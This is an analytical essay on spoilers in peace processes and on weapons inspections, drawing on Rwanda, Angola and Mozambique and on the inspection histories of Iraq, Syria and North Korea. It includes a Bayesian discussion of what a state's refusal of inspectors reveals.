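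### Rwanda: one threat, two audiences

In August 1993 the government of President Juvénal Habyarimana signed the Arusha Accords with the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army led mainly by Tutsi exiles. Under the accords, the two sides would share a transitional government with opposition parties. The UN sent about 2,500 peacekeepers. The Coalition for the Defense of the Republic (CDR), a Hutu extremist party with allies in Habyarimana's circle, had no place in the deal and tried to wreck it. Habyarimana kept postponing the installation of the transitional government for months.

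In January 1994 the Security Council made continued UN support depend on prompt implementation of the peace agreement. On April 5 it renewed the mission's mandate but gave the parties six weeks to set up the new institutions before it would review the UN's role. Habyarimana depended on foreign aid and had an interest in keeping the peacekeepers. On April 6 regional leaders pressed him at a summit in Dar es Salaam, and he reportedly agreed to go ahead. That evening someone shot down his plane as it approached Kigali, and the killing of Tutsi and of moderate Hutu politicians began within hours. Some investigators have blamed Hutu extremists for the attack on the plane, and others have blamed the RPF.

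The extremists saw the threat to withdraw as an opportunity. In January an informant from the militia of Habyarimana's party had told Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general commanding the UN force, about hidden weapons and a plan to kill Belgian peacekeepers. The plan's aim was to make Belgium pull out its contingent, the best equipped in the force. On April 7 Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium withdrew, and two weeks after the murders the Security Council cut the force to about 270. Over 800,000 Rwandans died in less than three months, according to Stedman.

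Stedman concludes that the threat of withdrawal succeeded in pressuring Habyarimana but also emboldened the CDR, which wanted the peacekeepers gone. He calls the strategy a blunt instrument because withdrawal would have hurt everyone who had kept their promises. The threat might have been good policy if Habyarimana had been the only obstacle. An inspectorate that threatens to suspend its visits faces the same problem when a government is divided. The threat will put pressure on officials who value a clean report, but those who are hiding something will hope the inspectors carry it out.

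It is harder to judge whether including the CDR would have helped. By March 1994 diplomats and UN officials were urging that it have a seat in the transitional parliament, hoping that a stake in the system would moderate it. The RPF refused, and the idea was never tried. *Peace building and spoilers*, an academic article summary from GSDRC, a research service for aid agencies, reports the argument that imposed or ill-conceived peace processes can themselves encourage spoiling. Critics of Arusha could cite the CDR's exclusion in support. Stedman, who classes the CDR as a total spoiler, thinks that a seat would only have given it another place from which to attack the accords. The preparations that Dallaire's informant described in January also suggest that the people making them were not holding out for parliamentary seats.

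Rwanda also shows how far a mission will go to preserve consent. When Dallaire told UN headquarters that he meant to search the arms caches, officials replied that this exceeded his mandate and instructed him to take the information to Habyarimana. Habyarimana led the party whose militia had allegedly hidden the weapons, and the officials were asking him to deal with the caches. In these cases, a search would have been the closest thing to a challenge inspection, and seizing even a few caches would have shown whether the UN's informant was reliable.

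Experts disagree about whether a larger or bolder force could have stopped the killing. Scott Feil, an American army officer, concluded in 1998 that 5,000 well-equipped troops could have made a great difference if they had arrived in the first two weeks. The political scientist Alan Kuperman answered that they could not have arrived fast enough to save more than a minority of the victims.

### Character or opportunity

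Stedman explains these outcomes by whether the strategy suited the type of spoiler. In his account, inducement suited RENAMO, a limited spoiler, but encouraged UNITA, a greedy one, to demand more. Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major dispute this reasoning in *The Perils of Profiling* (2006). They argue that a peace agreement survives or fails mainly because of the distribution of power among the parties and the rewards and penalties that outsiders use to encourage compliance. A party will probably fight if it can win more that way and settle if it can't, whatever it would ideally like. On this view, a party labelled "limited" may just be weak, and a custodian should study what each party can do, since its aims are hard to observe and change with its prospects.

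Marie-Joëlle Zahar, another political scientist, had already made a related criticism, arguing that signatories weigh what peace gives them against what they would lose by returning to war, and that custodians can alter both. Outsiders to the agreement lose nothing if it collapses, but they still need the means to attack it. A profile of a leader's personality leaves most of this out.

Explaining compliance by a party's type is also circular if the type is inferred only from whether the party eventually complied. Analysts usually classified RENAMO and UNITA after they knew the outcomes. In 1992 RENAMO had the worse reputation, and UNITA had long had American support as a democratic movement.

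Stedman's text contains several answers. He already defines the greedy spoiler by opportunity, so he does not claim that character explains everything. He also attributes the difference between success and failure to the custodians, who choose and carry out strategies, which is close to what Greenhill and Major recommend. But he rejects the idea that every party has the same aims.

Rwanda is his best evidence that some leaders care much less than others about their own losses. The extremists faced a disciplined army in the RPF, which resumed its offensive as soon as the massacres started and had driven the government out of most of the country by July. Military advantage could explain why the extremists wanted to break the accords, but not why they used so many soldiers and militiamen to kill civilians while they were losing a war.

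Power and opportunity can explain why Dhlakama made peace in Mozambique in 1992, as the critics would argue, without any reference to his character. RENAMO was broke, it had lost its patron, and its soldiers were rioting to be sent home, so a rational leader with any ambitions at all would have taken the money. A second test came in 2012, when Dhlakama went back to the bush with his armed guard. Mozambique had by then discovered large reserves of gas, so there was much more to fight over. In 2013, after the army overran his base, RENAMO declared the 1992 agreement dead. It fought on a small scale and asked for changes to the electoral system, posts in the army and control of provinces where it had won the most votes. Parliament met some of its demands on election rules, and RENAMO signed another cease-fire in 2014, fought again, and made a final peace in 2019, after Dhlakama's death. RENAMO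 became more willing to use violence as its opportunities grew, as the critics would expect, but its demands stayed limited, as Stedman would expect. The test is suggestive at best, because RENAMO was still too weak to demand much more.

Angola is hard to use as evidence for either reading. UNITA fought when it was strong and signed in 1994 after losing ground, as a greedy spoiler would, but so would any party in Greenhill and Major's account. The two readings should be easier to tell apart after 1999, when the army captured UNITA's main bases and sanctions began to hurt its diamond trade. A greedy spoiler should then have cut its goals sharply. Savimbi did ask the Catholic Church in 2001 to help restart talks, but he went on fighting until soldiers killed him in February 2002. UNITA's surviving commanders signed a cease-fire within six weeks. Stedman's supporters can argue that the leader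 was the source of the problem, and critics can argue that his army was starving. Both were true, so the speed of the peace doesn't show which explanation is right. One could reclassify Savimbi as a total spoiler from the start, but a classification made after his death would not have helped Anstee in 1992.

E-International Relations' *Reconciling Actor-Based and Context-Based Theories* argues that policy makers could combine the strategies the two approaches recommend. This is more or less what happened in Mozambique, where Ajello identified RENAMO's fears, and the donors, the neighboring countries and the drought made it harder for RENAMO to refuse.

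The critics advise custodians to watch capabilities because intentions are hidden. This advice works less well for inspections than for ordinary peacekeeping, because a refusal of access hides capabilities too. UN observers did not know how many soldiers the Khmer Rouge had in 1993 or how many UNITA had held back in 1998, and the parties' ability to conceal this was part of their power. Some things remain visible from outside, such as income, trade, foreign patrons and the loss or gain of territory, and these would have distinguished UNITA from RENAMO fairly well in 1992. An inspectorate facing a refusal could reasonably start by examining the refuser's finances.

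### What the larger studies count

Because these cases are few and complicated, it helps to look at statistics on a larger set of civil wars. Walter's *Committing to Peace* (2002) examined negotiations to end civil wars between 1940 and 1992 and found that only a third led to a settlement that the parties carried out. Combatants almost always went back to war unless a third party enforced or verified the terms. This is encouraging for inspectors, but parties choose whether to admit a third party, and those that do may already be more willing to make peace. That makes it difficult to separate the effect of monitoring from the effect of willingness in such data.

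Andrew Reiter built a dataset of civil war peace agreements signed from 1990 to 2011. His book chapter *Where Spoiling Occurs* (2016) counts spoiling, as he defines it, after about 22 percent of agreements (65 of 301) and in a third of peace processes (46 of 138). The share is higher for processes because a process often includes several agreements, any of which a spoiler may attack.

Reiter's *Who Spoils and Why* (2016) separates violence meant to end an agreement ("termination spoiling") from violence meant to change its terms or how the parties carry it out ("modification spoiling"). It reports that the two are equally common, and that governments, armies and paramilitaries engage in spoiling, as rebels do. Reiter concludes that spoiling is a tactic that serves many goals and is not peculiar to extremists who oppose peace. This supports the caution that refusal by itself is poor evidence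 of total aims. His categories still depend on what the spoiler was trying to achieve, however, so he also has to infer intentions, though with the advantage of hindsight.

Some of Reiter's findings fit the African cases badly. He finds that termination spoiling is mainly used by weak groups, and that outsiders are more likely to challenge agreements where there are few resources to loot. UNITA was strong, had signed the agreement, and controlled diamonds. The conflict over resources may be only apparent, because Reiter's finding concerns whether outsiders attack a settlement, while Stedman's condition concerns whether a party that is already resisting can be bought. A group with mines may have less reason to attack an agreement and also less reason to accept payment for honoring one. Still, Reiter's larger sample does not support generalizing from Angola that natural wealth produces spoilers,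 at least among outsiders.

Reiter finds that modification spoiling, in which a party uses violence to get a better deal from an agreement it wants to keep, is more likely where the stakes are highest, especially after comprehensive agreements, in wars for control of the central government, and in more open political systems. RENAMO's last-minute boycott had the same purpose, but it was a nonviolent political threat. Because Reiter studies the strategic use of violence, a study like his would miss most of what RENAMO did between 1992 and 1994, including the conduct that worried UN monitors most.

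Findley's *Spoiling the Peace or Seeking the Spoils* (2007), a doctoral thesis, reports that spoiling occurs throughout peace processes, often for different reasons and with different effects at different stages. It used a computer simulation of interacting factions to generate hypotheses, then tested them on all civil wars from 1945 to 1999 and on case studies of Bosnia and Rhodesia. Savimbi fits this finding reasonably well. He had reason to cooperate before an election that he expected to win and to fight after he lost, and his underlying aim may have stayed the same throughout.

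Desirée Nilsson's *Partial Peace* (2008) compares settlements after the Cold War and finds that signatories were no more likely to return to fighting each other when another rebel group stayed outside the deal. Her explanation is that signatories already know who is missing and take that into account. The excluded group may keep fighting, so the country as a whole may not be at peace, but the deal among the others can hold. This finding is statistical support for the departing train strategy, and it suggests that a custodian need not give in to every holdout for fear that the whole agreement will collapse.

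Nilsson's result applies to inspections only where the members' safety does not depend on the missing party. States can keep inspecting one another's chemical plants after one member leaves, and each still learns something useful. If the missing party could build a weapon that threatens all the others, the members' continued compliance may not last, and data on civil wars cannot show how long it would. These datasets count parties that took up arms, and none of them records the events that make up most inspection disputes, such as a visa denied, a camera switched off or a building left off the list. Inspectors can best use them to avoid undue alarm, since even armed groups in recent civil wars complied with agreements more often than they tried to destroy them.

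## Iraq and Syria: what inspectors learned after the regimes fell

A government that keeps inspectors out usually stays in control of the site, so outsiders seldom learn whether it was hiding anything. Iraq and Syria are exceptions because their regimes fell. After an American-led invasion overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003, a team of American, British and Australian specialists searched Iraq and questioned the people who had run its weapons programs. They found that Saddam, who had obstructed inspectors on and off for twelve years, had almost no banned weapons left. After rebels drove Bashar al-Assad out of Damascus in December 2024, Syria's new government opened his sites to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. Assad had given up a large arsenal under international supervision, but it turned out that he had kept part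 of his program.

### Iraq: a mandate to disarm a defeated state

In April 1991, weeks after a coalition had driven Iraq's army out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687. It required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometers, for destruction under international supervision. The IAEA handled the nuclear program, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. The Council would end its embargo on Iraqi oil once it agreed that Iraq had disarmed. Iraq could not escape these duties by leaving a treaty, as North Korea later did, because they came from the Council. Iraq accepted the terms within days, but inspectors still had to negotiate entry when they arrived at sites.

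In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of IAEA inspectors who were trying to photograph trucks carrying uranium-enrichment equipment. In September another team found papers on nuclear weapons work in a Baghdad office building. When the inspectors refused to hand the papers back, guards trapped them in the parking lot for four days. In July 1992 inspectors waited outside the Ministry of Agriculture for more than two weeks. When a team finally got in, it found no weapons documents, and nobody could say whether any had ever been there.

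Iraq's biological program was a clearer case of concealment. Iraq denied until 1995 that it had ever made biological weapons. UNSCOM's experts found from import records that the country had bought tonnes of bacterial growth medium, far more than its hospitals could have used. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. The next month Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with the agents, and led inspectors to crates of documents that it said Kamel had hidden on a chicken farm. Kamel also told UN interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, but by then few people were willing to believe it.

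### What UNSCOM destroyed, and how it lost access

UNSCOM achieved a great deal despite the obstruction. It supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and about 3,000 tonnes of the chemicals used to make it. It also demolished Al Hakam, the main biological weapons factory, in 1996, and accounted for all but two of the 819 Scud missiles Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union.

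The weapons that Iraq had destroyed on its own were harder to verify. Iraq told UNSCOM in 1992 that it had secretly destroyed many weapons the previous summer, with few records. Inspectors dug up fragments and confirmed that Iraq had destroyed some weapons, but they could not establish how many. UNSCOM therefore listed large quantities as unaccounted for, and many governments took this to mean that Iraq still had them.

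From 1996 UNSCOM tried to investigate the concealment itself, which led it to the Special Security Organization. UNSCOM suspected this organization of moving weapons and files out of the inspectors' way, but it also protected Saddam. Its guards would have turned away a foreign search team either to hide weapons and files or to protect him. Iraq accused the inspectors of spying. The accusation was convenient for Iraq, but it had some merit, since American newspapers reported in early 1999 that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services.

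Iraq ordered UNSCOM's American inspectors out in 1997, and Russia negotiated their return. In February 1998, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan went to Baghdad and settled a dispute over eight presidential sites by agreeing that diplomats would accompany the inspectors there.

By then Iraq had less reason to expect a reward for complying. Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, had said in March 1997 that the United States did not think sanctions should end just because Iraq met its weapons obligations. In August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with inspections, and on October 31 it ended the remaining monitoring. The same day, President Clinton signed a law that made Saddam's removal an aim of American policy. Inducement works only if the custodian can deliver what it promises, and the Security Council could not lift the embargo over an American veto.

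Iraq backed down in November, when American bombers were already in the air, but the respite lasted only a month. On December 15 Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat heading UNSCOM, reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. He withdrew his staff the next day, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. The inspectors left because of the coming air strikes, although politicians later said that Saddam had thrown them out. He had certainly made their work impossible, and Iraq then refused to let them return.

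### Inspectors go back in 2002

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. Its inspectors were UN employees, whereas UNSCOM had borrowed most of its staff from governments, which partly answered Iraq's complaint about spies. Iraq still refused to admit UNMOVIC for almost three years, then agreed in September 2002, when the United States was openly preparing to invade. In November the Council adopted Resolution 1441, which offered Iraq a final opportunity to comply and demanded unrestricted access to every site.

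This time Iraq let the inspectors in. Between late November and mid-March, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that no UN team had visited before. Inspectors found a small number of empty chemical warheads and established that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly farther than 150 kilometers. Iraq destroyed about 70 of these missiles under supervision before the inspectors left.

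Blix thought Iraq's cooperation was generally good on process but poor on substance. Iraq let his teams in but could not show what had become of the weapons UNSCOM had listed as unaccounted for. He warned the Council against assuming the weapons still existed and said he needed a few more months. The US government interpreted the same gaps as deception. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, played the Council a recording of an Iraqi officer ordering a colleague to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions. Kevin Woods and colleagues, who studied captured Iraqi records for the US military, later argued that the officer had been trying to make sure his units complied. The invasion began on March 20, two days after the UN had withdrawn its inspectors.

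### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The Iraq Survey Group, the coalition's search team, employed more than a thousand people and did not need anyone's consent. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, published its main report in the fall of 2004. His team concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons program and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and found no credible signs that it had resumed making chemical weapons. Iraq seemed to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and it gave up the program after UNSCOM demolished Al Hakam.

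Iraq had not fully complied. The group found undeclared plans for longer-range missiles and small secret laboratories run by Iraq's intelligence service. It also recovered some old chemical shells, and The New York Times reported in 2014 that American troops had found about 5,000 chemical munitions between 2004 and 2011. Iraq had made all of them before 1991, and many were corroded leftovers from its war with Iran. They could still injure the soldiers who handled them, but they were not the active stockpile that the invading governments had described.

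Duelfer concluded that Saddam endured sanctions and risked an invasion to protect so little because he had two audiences. He needed the Security Council to believe that he had disarmed, so that it would lift sanctions, and he wanted Iran to suspect that he hadn't. Saddam thought that chemical weapons had saved Iraq in its war with Iran in the 1980s. After his capture he told George Piro, an FBI interrogator, that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react to his keeping inspectors out. Duelfer also concluded that Saddam meant to rebuild his programs once sanctions had ended. The group found no written plan, and this conclusion rested largely on what Saddam's aides had understood from him.

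In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), which draws on Iraqi records, the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer disputes the idea that Iraq was deliberately bluffing. In her account, Iraq's leaders wavered over how much past deception to admit, because each confession would make inspectors more suspicious and might bring more punishment. They also struggled to get subordinates who had spent years hiding things to reveal them. Her explanation fits the regime's last months better, because in December 2002 Saddam told his generals that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, and his government was telling the world the same. He may have been bluffing for part of the 1990s and unable to undo the effect later. His remarks to Piro also deserve some caution, since a prisoner has reason to describe his failures as strategy.

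The two accounts imply different types of spoiler. In Duelfer's, Saddam was a greedy spoiler in Stedman's sense, since he gave up weapons under pressure but kept the ambition to have them again. Duelfer's team estimated that he had also earned about $11 billion outside UN controls, which made sanctions easier to bear. In Braut-Hegghammer's account, he was closer to a limited spoiler who wanted sanctions to end and did not know how to come clean. By 2002 the US government was treating him as a total spoiler, although sanctions, inspections and the threat of force had stopped his programs, so he had been responding to pressure all along.

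### Syria gives up the weapons it declares

On August 21, 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus. Estimates of the dead range from 1,144 to 1,466, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. The Syrian government denied responsibility and blamed rebels. The United States and its allies threatened air strikes, and Russia, Assad's main ally, joined the Americans in pressing him to give up his chemical weapons instead. Syria acceded to the Chemical Weapons Convention on September 14.

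The threat of force worked quickly in Syria. The United States demanded something specific that Assad could survive without, and Russia had reason to push him because a deal would spare its ally from bombing. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed during a civil war. The chemicals had left the country by the middle of 2014. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared. UNSCOM had destroyed more in Iraq, about 3,700 tonnes of agent and precursors, but that took several years of confrontation.

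### The gaps in the declaration, and the attacks that followed

The OPCW could check what Syria had declared much more easily than what it had left out. Since 2014 its staff have raised 26 issues with the declaration, some involving large quantities of agent and munitions that Syria may never have declared. By May 2026 they had resolved only seven. More than 20 meetings with Syrian officials had failed to clear up the questions by late 2020, according to al-bab's *'Outstanding issues' fuel suspicion that Syria is hiding chemical weapons* (2020). From 2021 Syria refused a visa to the lead expert of the OPCW's declaration team, which delayed the next round of talks. Assad's government never left the treaty or shut the OPCW out altogether. It kept attending meetings and answering questions, but its answers remained inconsistent.

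Chemical attacks continued in the meantime. Investigators from the OPCW and the UN found that government forces dropped chlorine on several towns in 2014 and 2015, and that the government was responsible for a sarin attack on Khan Sheikhoun in April 2017. They also found that Islamic State had used mustard agent. In November 2017 Russia vetoed a Security Council extension of the investigators' mandate. Russia has no veto in the OPCW, whose members set up their own team in 2018 to identify attackers. In 2020 that team concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017.

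The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open issues. Syria did none of these things, and in April 2021 the full membership suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office. The penalty had little effect on a government that had Russia's protection and had already survived American missile strikes in 2017 and 2018. Assad had given up his declared weapons when he expected heavy bombing, and he went back to using chemicals when the likely punishment was smaller. A greedy spoiler behaves this way, though a limited one fighting for survival might have done the same.

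### The inspection nobody has requested

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request a challenge inspection at any site on another member's territory, declared or not. It sends the request to the OPCW's Director-General and the Executive Council, and the Council can stop the inspection by a three-quarters majority within twelve hours. The suspected state gets at least twelve hours' notice before the team lands. It must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them in within 108 hours.

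The state has no right to refuse, but it can limit what the inspectors see. Under a procedure called managed access, it may cover equipment, shut down computers and restrict the team to a random selection of rooms, if it makes every reasonable effort to address the suspicion another way. Inspectors can monitor traffic leaving the site while they wait, but a state with four or five days' warning could still move a good deal of paper and perhaps some equipment.

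No member state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997, and the OPCW has only rehearsed them. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University, 2026) observes that these inspections "go uninvoked when a violator has a great-power patron." It proposes that a treaty on AI trigger such inspections automatically, so that no state has to make the accusation.

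Syria fits their observation, but they offer no cases or data to support it. The record cannot really be used to test it, because nobody has requested a challenge inspection of any state, with or without a patron. A patron could not easily block a request, because it would need three-quarters of the Executive Council on its side. Its influence comes later, when a finding of non-compliance reaches the Security Council, and a potential accuser may therefore decide that a request is pointless.

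Accusers have other reasons to hold back. They may have to reveal intelligence sources, and an inspection that finds nothing would help the suspect. In Syria, the OPCW's special decision of September 2013 already allowed the organization to inspect sites that other members named, so a formal challenge would have added legal weight but not much access.

### What the OPCW has found since Assad fell

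In February 2025 the OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, visited Damascus and spoke of a reset after "eleven years of obstruction," according to Global Issues' *Syria* (2025). That March and April, inspectors visited a dozen sites in and around the capital. By then the OPCW had information that more than 100 locations, besides the 26 that Assad had declared, might have been involved in the chemical weapons program.

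By May 2026 OPCW teams had visited more than 20 locations. They thought the convention might require Syria to declare at least four of them, but had yet to establish what had happened there. Samples from decaying buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. That month inspectors also found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at sites on the coast and in central Syria, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. UN News' *Syria* reported that the rockets included the type used in Ghouta. In June the new government corrected the declaration it had inherited, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and the munitions, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

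The Executive Council restored Syria's rights on July 9. The 2021 decision required Syria to first complete all the measures that Assad had ignored, and as late as May it had completed none. The members had avoided this requirement in November 2025 by letting the Council take progress into account, while stating that their decision set no precedent. Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) describes the restoration as a reward for constructive engagement. That seems sensible for a government that did not build the weapons, but Syria regained its vote before anyone had established what Assad had kept.

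*OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), from the Syrian state news agency in November, is the most recent account. Sabrina Dallafior, Arias's successor, told OPCW members that inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. Early in November, a team identified what it believes to be equipment for producing or using chemical weapons.

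The size of the hidden program is still uncertain. The American envoy to the UN described the items Syria was destroying as Category 3 weapons, including empty bombs and rockets, according to News' *Syria announces 1st chemical materials destruction since fall of Assad regime* (2026). Empty bombs are less alarming than full ones, and most of the 100 or so extra locations are still only suspected sites. Assad's forces may also have used, moved or destroyed some of what they kept. Russia's ambassador still questions the findings against the former government, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). The new government has an interest in exposing its predecessor, but inspectors took their own samples and found munitions at the sites.

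Syria's cooperation has not removed every obstacle. In January 2026 inspectors learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The OPCW withdrew its staff for several weeks in the spring because of fighting in the region, and Syria says Israeli strikes have forced it to cancel other visits. Air strikes would also interrupt inspections in Iran. In Stedman's theory, a spoiler can change type if its leader drives its behavior and someone else takes over. Syria's change of policy after Assad is a very clear example.

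### What a refusal proves

A refusal is evidence of a hidden program only if a government that has one is more likely to refuse than a government that doesn't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that inspectors think there is a 20 percent chance that a state has a hidden program. It would refuse inspection 90 percent of the time if it had one, and 30 percent of the time if it didn't, perhaps because it feared spies or wanted to bargain. A refusal should then raise the inspectors' estimate to about 43 percent.

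Out of 100 such states, 20 have a program and 18 of those refuse. Of the 80 without a program, 24 refuse. That makes 42 refusals, 18 of them by states with something to hide, so the probability of a program after a refusal is 18 out of 42:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

The refusal raises the probability that the state is hiding something from 20 to 43 percent, so the state is still more likely than not to be hiding nothing. A second refusal would raise the figure to 69 percent if it were independent of the first, but it usually isn't. A government that has decided to keep foreigners out of its palaces will do so every time, so a tenth refusal adds almost no evidence to the first.

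Iraq had unusually strong reasons to refuse inspection even if it had no weapons. Saddam feared for his life and may have wanted Iran to be unsure whether he had weapons, and some inspectors really were helping American intelligence. If the chance of an innocent refusal is 70 percent instead of 30, again an invented figure, the probability of weapons after a refusal is only about 24 percent. But that assumes a starting probability of 20 percent, which was too low for Iraq because the government had lied about its biological weapons for four years. If the starting probability is 60 percent, a refusal raises it to about 66. Officials in 2002 therefore had good grounds for suspicion, but mostly because of Iraq's past conduct rather than its refusals.

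UNMOVIC's inspections should have changed the invading governments' minds more than they did. Suppose that a search on that scale had a 70 percent chance of finding an active program if there was one. Finding none would then cut the probability that a program existed from 66 percent to about 37 percent. The real chance of detection is debatable, and a lower one would justify a smaller drop. Still, the governments gave three and a half months of access less weight than four years of refusal, even though the access was better evidence.

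The same reasoning applies to cooperation, which can mislead, as Syria shows. A cheating state risks little by admitting inspectors to declared sites, since it chose which sites to declare. Suppose a state with a hidden program would admit them 60 percent of the time and an honest state 90 percent of the time. If the initial probability of a hidden program is 20 percent, admitting inspectors lowers it only to about 14 percent. The destruction of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals made Syria much less dangerous, but it was weak evidence that nothing remained.

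Better evidence came from outside the declared sites. UN and OPCW investigators compared samples from Khan Sheikhoun with the chemicals Syria had surrendered, and concluded that the sarin had most likely been made with a precursor from Syria's original stockpile. Assad's government had told the OPCW that it had given up all its stockpile three years earlier.

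## North Korea: an inspected state that left the treaty

Laboratory analysis of samples also showed that North Korea had made a false declaration, but inspectors never learned how much it had hidden, and its government is still in power. North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and refused a special inspection in 1993. It then accepted limited monitoring in return for oil and a promise of reactors, but announced in 2003 that it had left the treaty. It has since carried out six nuclear tests, and the IAEA now monitors it from outside the country.

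### What the samples revealed

North Korea took more than six years to bring its safeguards agreement into force, but at first it seemed eager to show inspectors around. In May 1992, a spokesman for its atomic energy ministry promised a visiting delegation that inspectors could see sites the agreement didn't cover, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, toured the country's nuclear installations that month. Officials showed the agency less than 100 grams of plutonium, which they said they had extracted from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990, at a nearly finished plant in the Yongbyon nuclear complex.

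Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste. Extraction always leaves a trace of plutonium in the waste, which should have the same mix of isotopes as the extracted plutonium if both come from the same batch of fuel. The samples did not match. The analysis also suggested that the plant had run several times. In an April 1993 briefing to the Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), Blix compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves from different pairs, and said that the other two gloves must be somewhere. He could not say whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

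North Korea doesn't seem to have expected this. In an oral history from PNNL, an American government laboratory, a speaker recalls that North Korean officials readily agreed to sampling because they did not know what analysts could learn from it.

The agency then looked for the missing waste. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but extracting each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste, which is much harder to hide. In September 1992 North Korea let two IAEA officials into a building at Yongbyon that it described as a one-story military site. Satellite pictures taken during construction showed a lower floor that landscaping had since hidden. Other pictures showed a second site, laid out like a waste store, being covered with earth and newly planted trees.

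### The special inspection and the first notice to leave

On February 9, 1993, Blix requested a special inspection of both sites. The agency had never used this procedure to seek entry to a site that a state had not declared. North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the agency was using information from a third party, according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). Blix replied that military equipment did not exempt a building inside a nuclear complex from inspection, and he offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets.

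A government that feared for its security might well have made the same objections. The United States and South Korea were about to resume Team Spirit, a large military exercise they had canceled the year before, and North Korea declared a "state of semi-war" in response. But Blix's offer tested whether fear explained the objections, much as Akashi's offer to change the troops at Pailin had tested the Khmer Rouge. North Korea's atomic energy minister refused to discuss special inspections at all.

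On March 12 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' warning. The IAEA's Board found the country in non-compliance on April 1, and in May the Security Council called on it to comply but imposed no penalty. On June 11, after talks with American diplomats, North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect.

North Korea then claimed a special status, neither fully in the treaty nor out of it. It would let the agency preserve "continuity of safeguards", mainly by maintaining cameras and seals, but not carry out full inspections. In August 1993 it agreed to admit a team only to change tapes and batteries, as Blix reported in the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993). The following March it blocked agreed work at the reprocessing plant, then permitted some of it as "a special exception" because of progress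 in its talks with the United States. The agency said it could not accept a link between inspections and talks with another government, but North Korea controlled access to the sites and imposed the link anyway.

The worst loss of evidence came in May 1994. North Korea said that the fuel in its small reactor at Yongbyon was the first load since the reactor started in 1986. If that was false, North Korea could have removed an earlier load and secretly extracted the plutonium. Inspectors could have checked by setting aside selected rods as operators unloaded the reactor and measuring them later. North Korea unloaded the fuel without allowing this, and it rejected three alternatives that the IAEA considered technically sound and safe. By early June inspectors could no longer make the check, and the agency's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic*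 (1994) calls the situation irreversible.

The Board suspended most technical aid, and North Korea quit the IAEA but not the NPT. The United States was seeking sanctions and reviewing plans to bomb Yongbyon when former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June. After he met the country's leader, Kim Il Sung, North Korea let inspectors stay and opened negotiations with the United States.

### What the freeze stopped, and what it missed

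The two governments signed the Agreed Framework on October 21, 1994. North Korea would freeze the small reactor, the reprocessing plant, the fuel factory and two larger unfinished reactors, and eventually dismantle them. In return, an American-led consortium would supply two reactors of a type less useful for making bombs, with a target date of 2003. It would also supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. The United States also agreed to ease trade barriers and move toward normal relations.

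The bargain left the 1993 dispute unresolved and postponed the special inspection for at least five years (Congressional Research Service, 2001). North Korea did not have to satisfy the IAEA about its past nuclear activities until it was due to receive the key nuclear components for the first new reactor. American negotiators accepted uncertainty about a small, old stock of plutonium to stop North Korea from producing a much larger one.

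The freeze achieved that aim. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon continuously for eight years and kept more than 8,000 spent fuel rods under seal, containing enough plutonium for perhaps five or six weapons. North Korea also stopped building its larger reactors. One of them, due for completion in 1995, could have produced 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads, according to an IAEA history on a United Nations website. From 1996 to 2002, that would have been enough for 35 to 70 warheads. The real number would surely have been lower, since North Korea might have finished the reactor late and run it badly, but it would still have been large.

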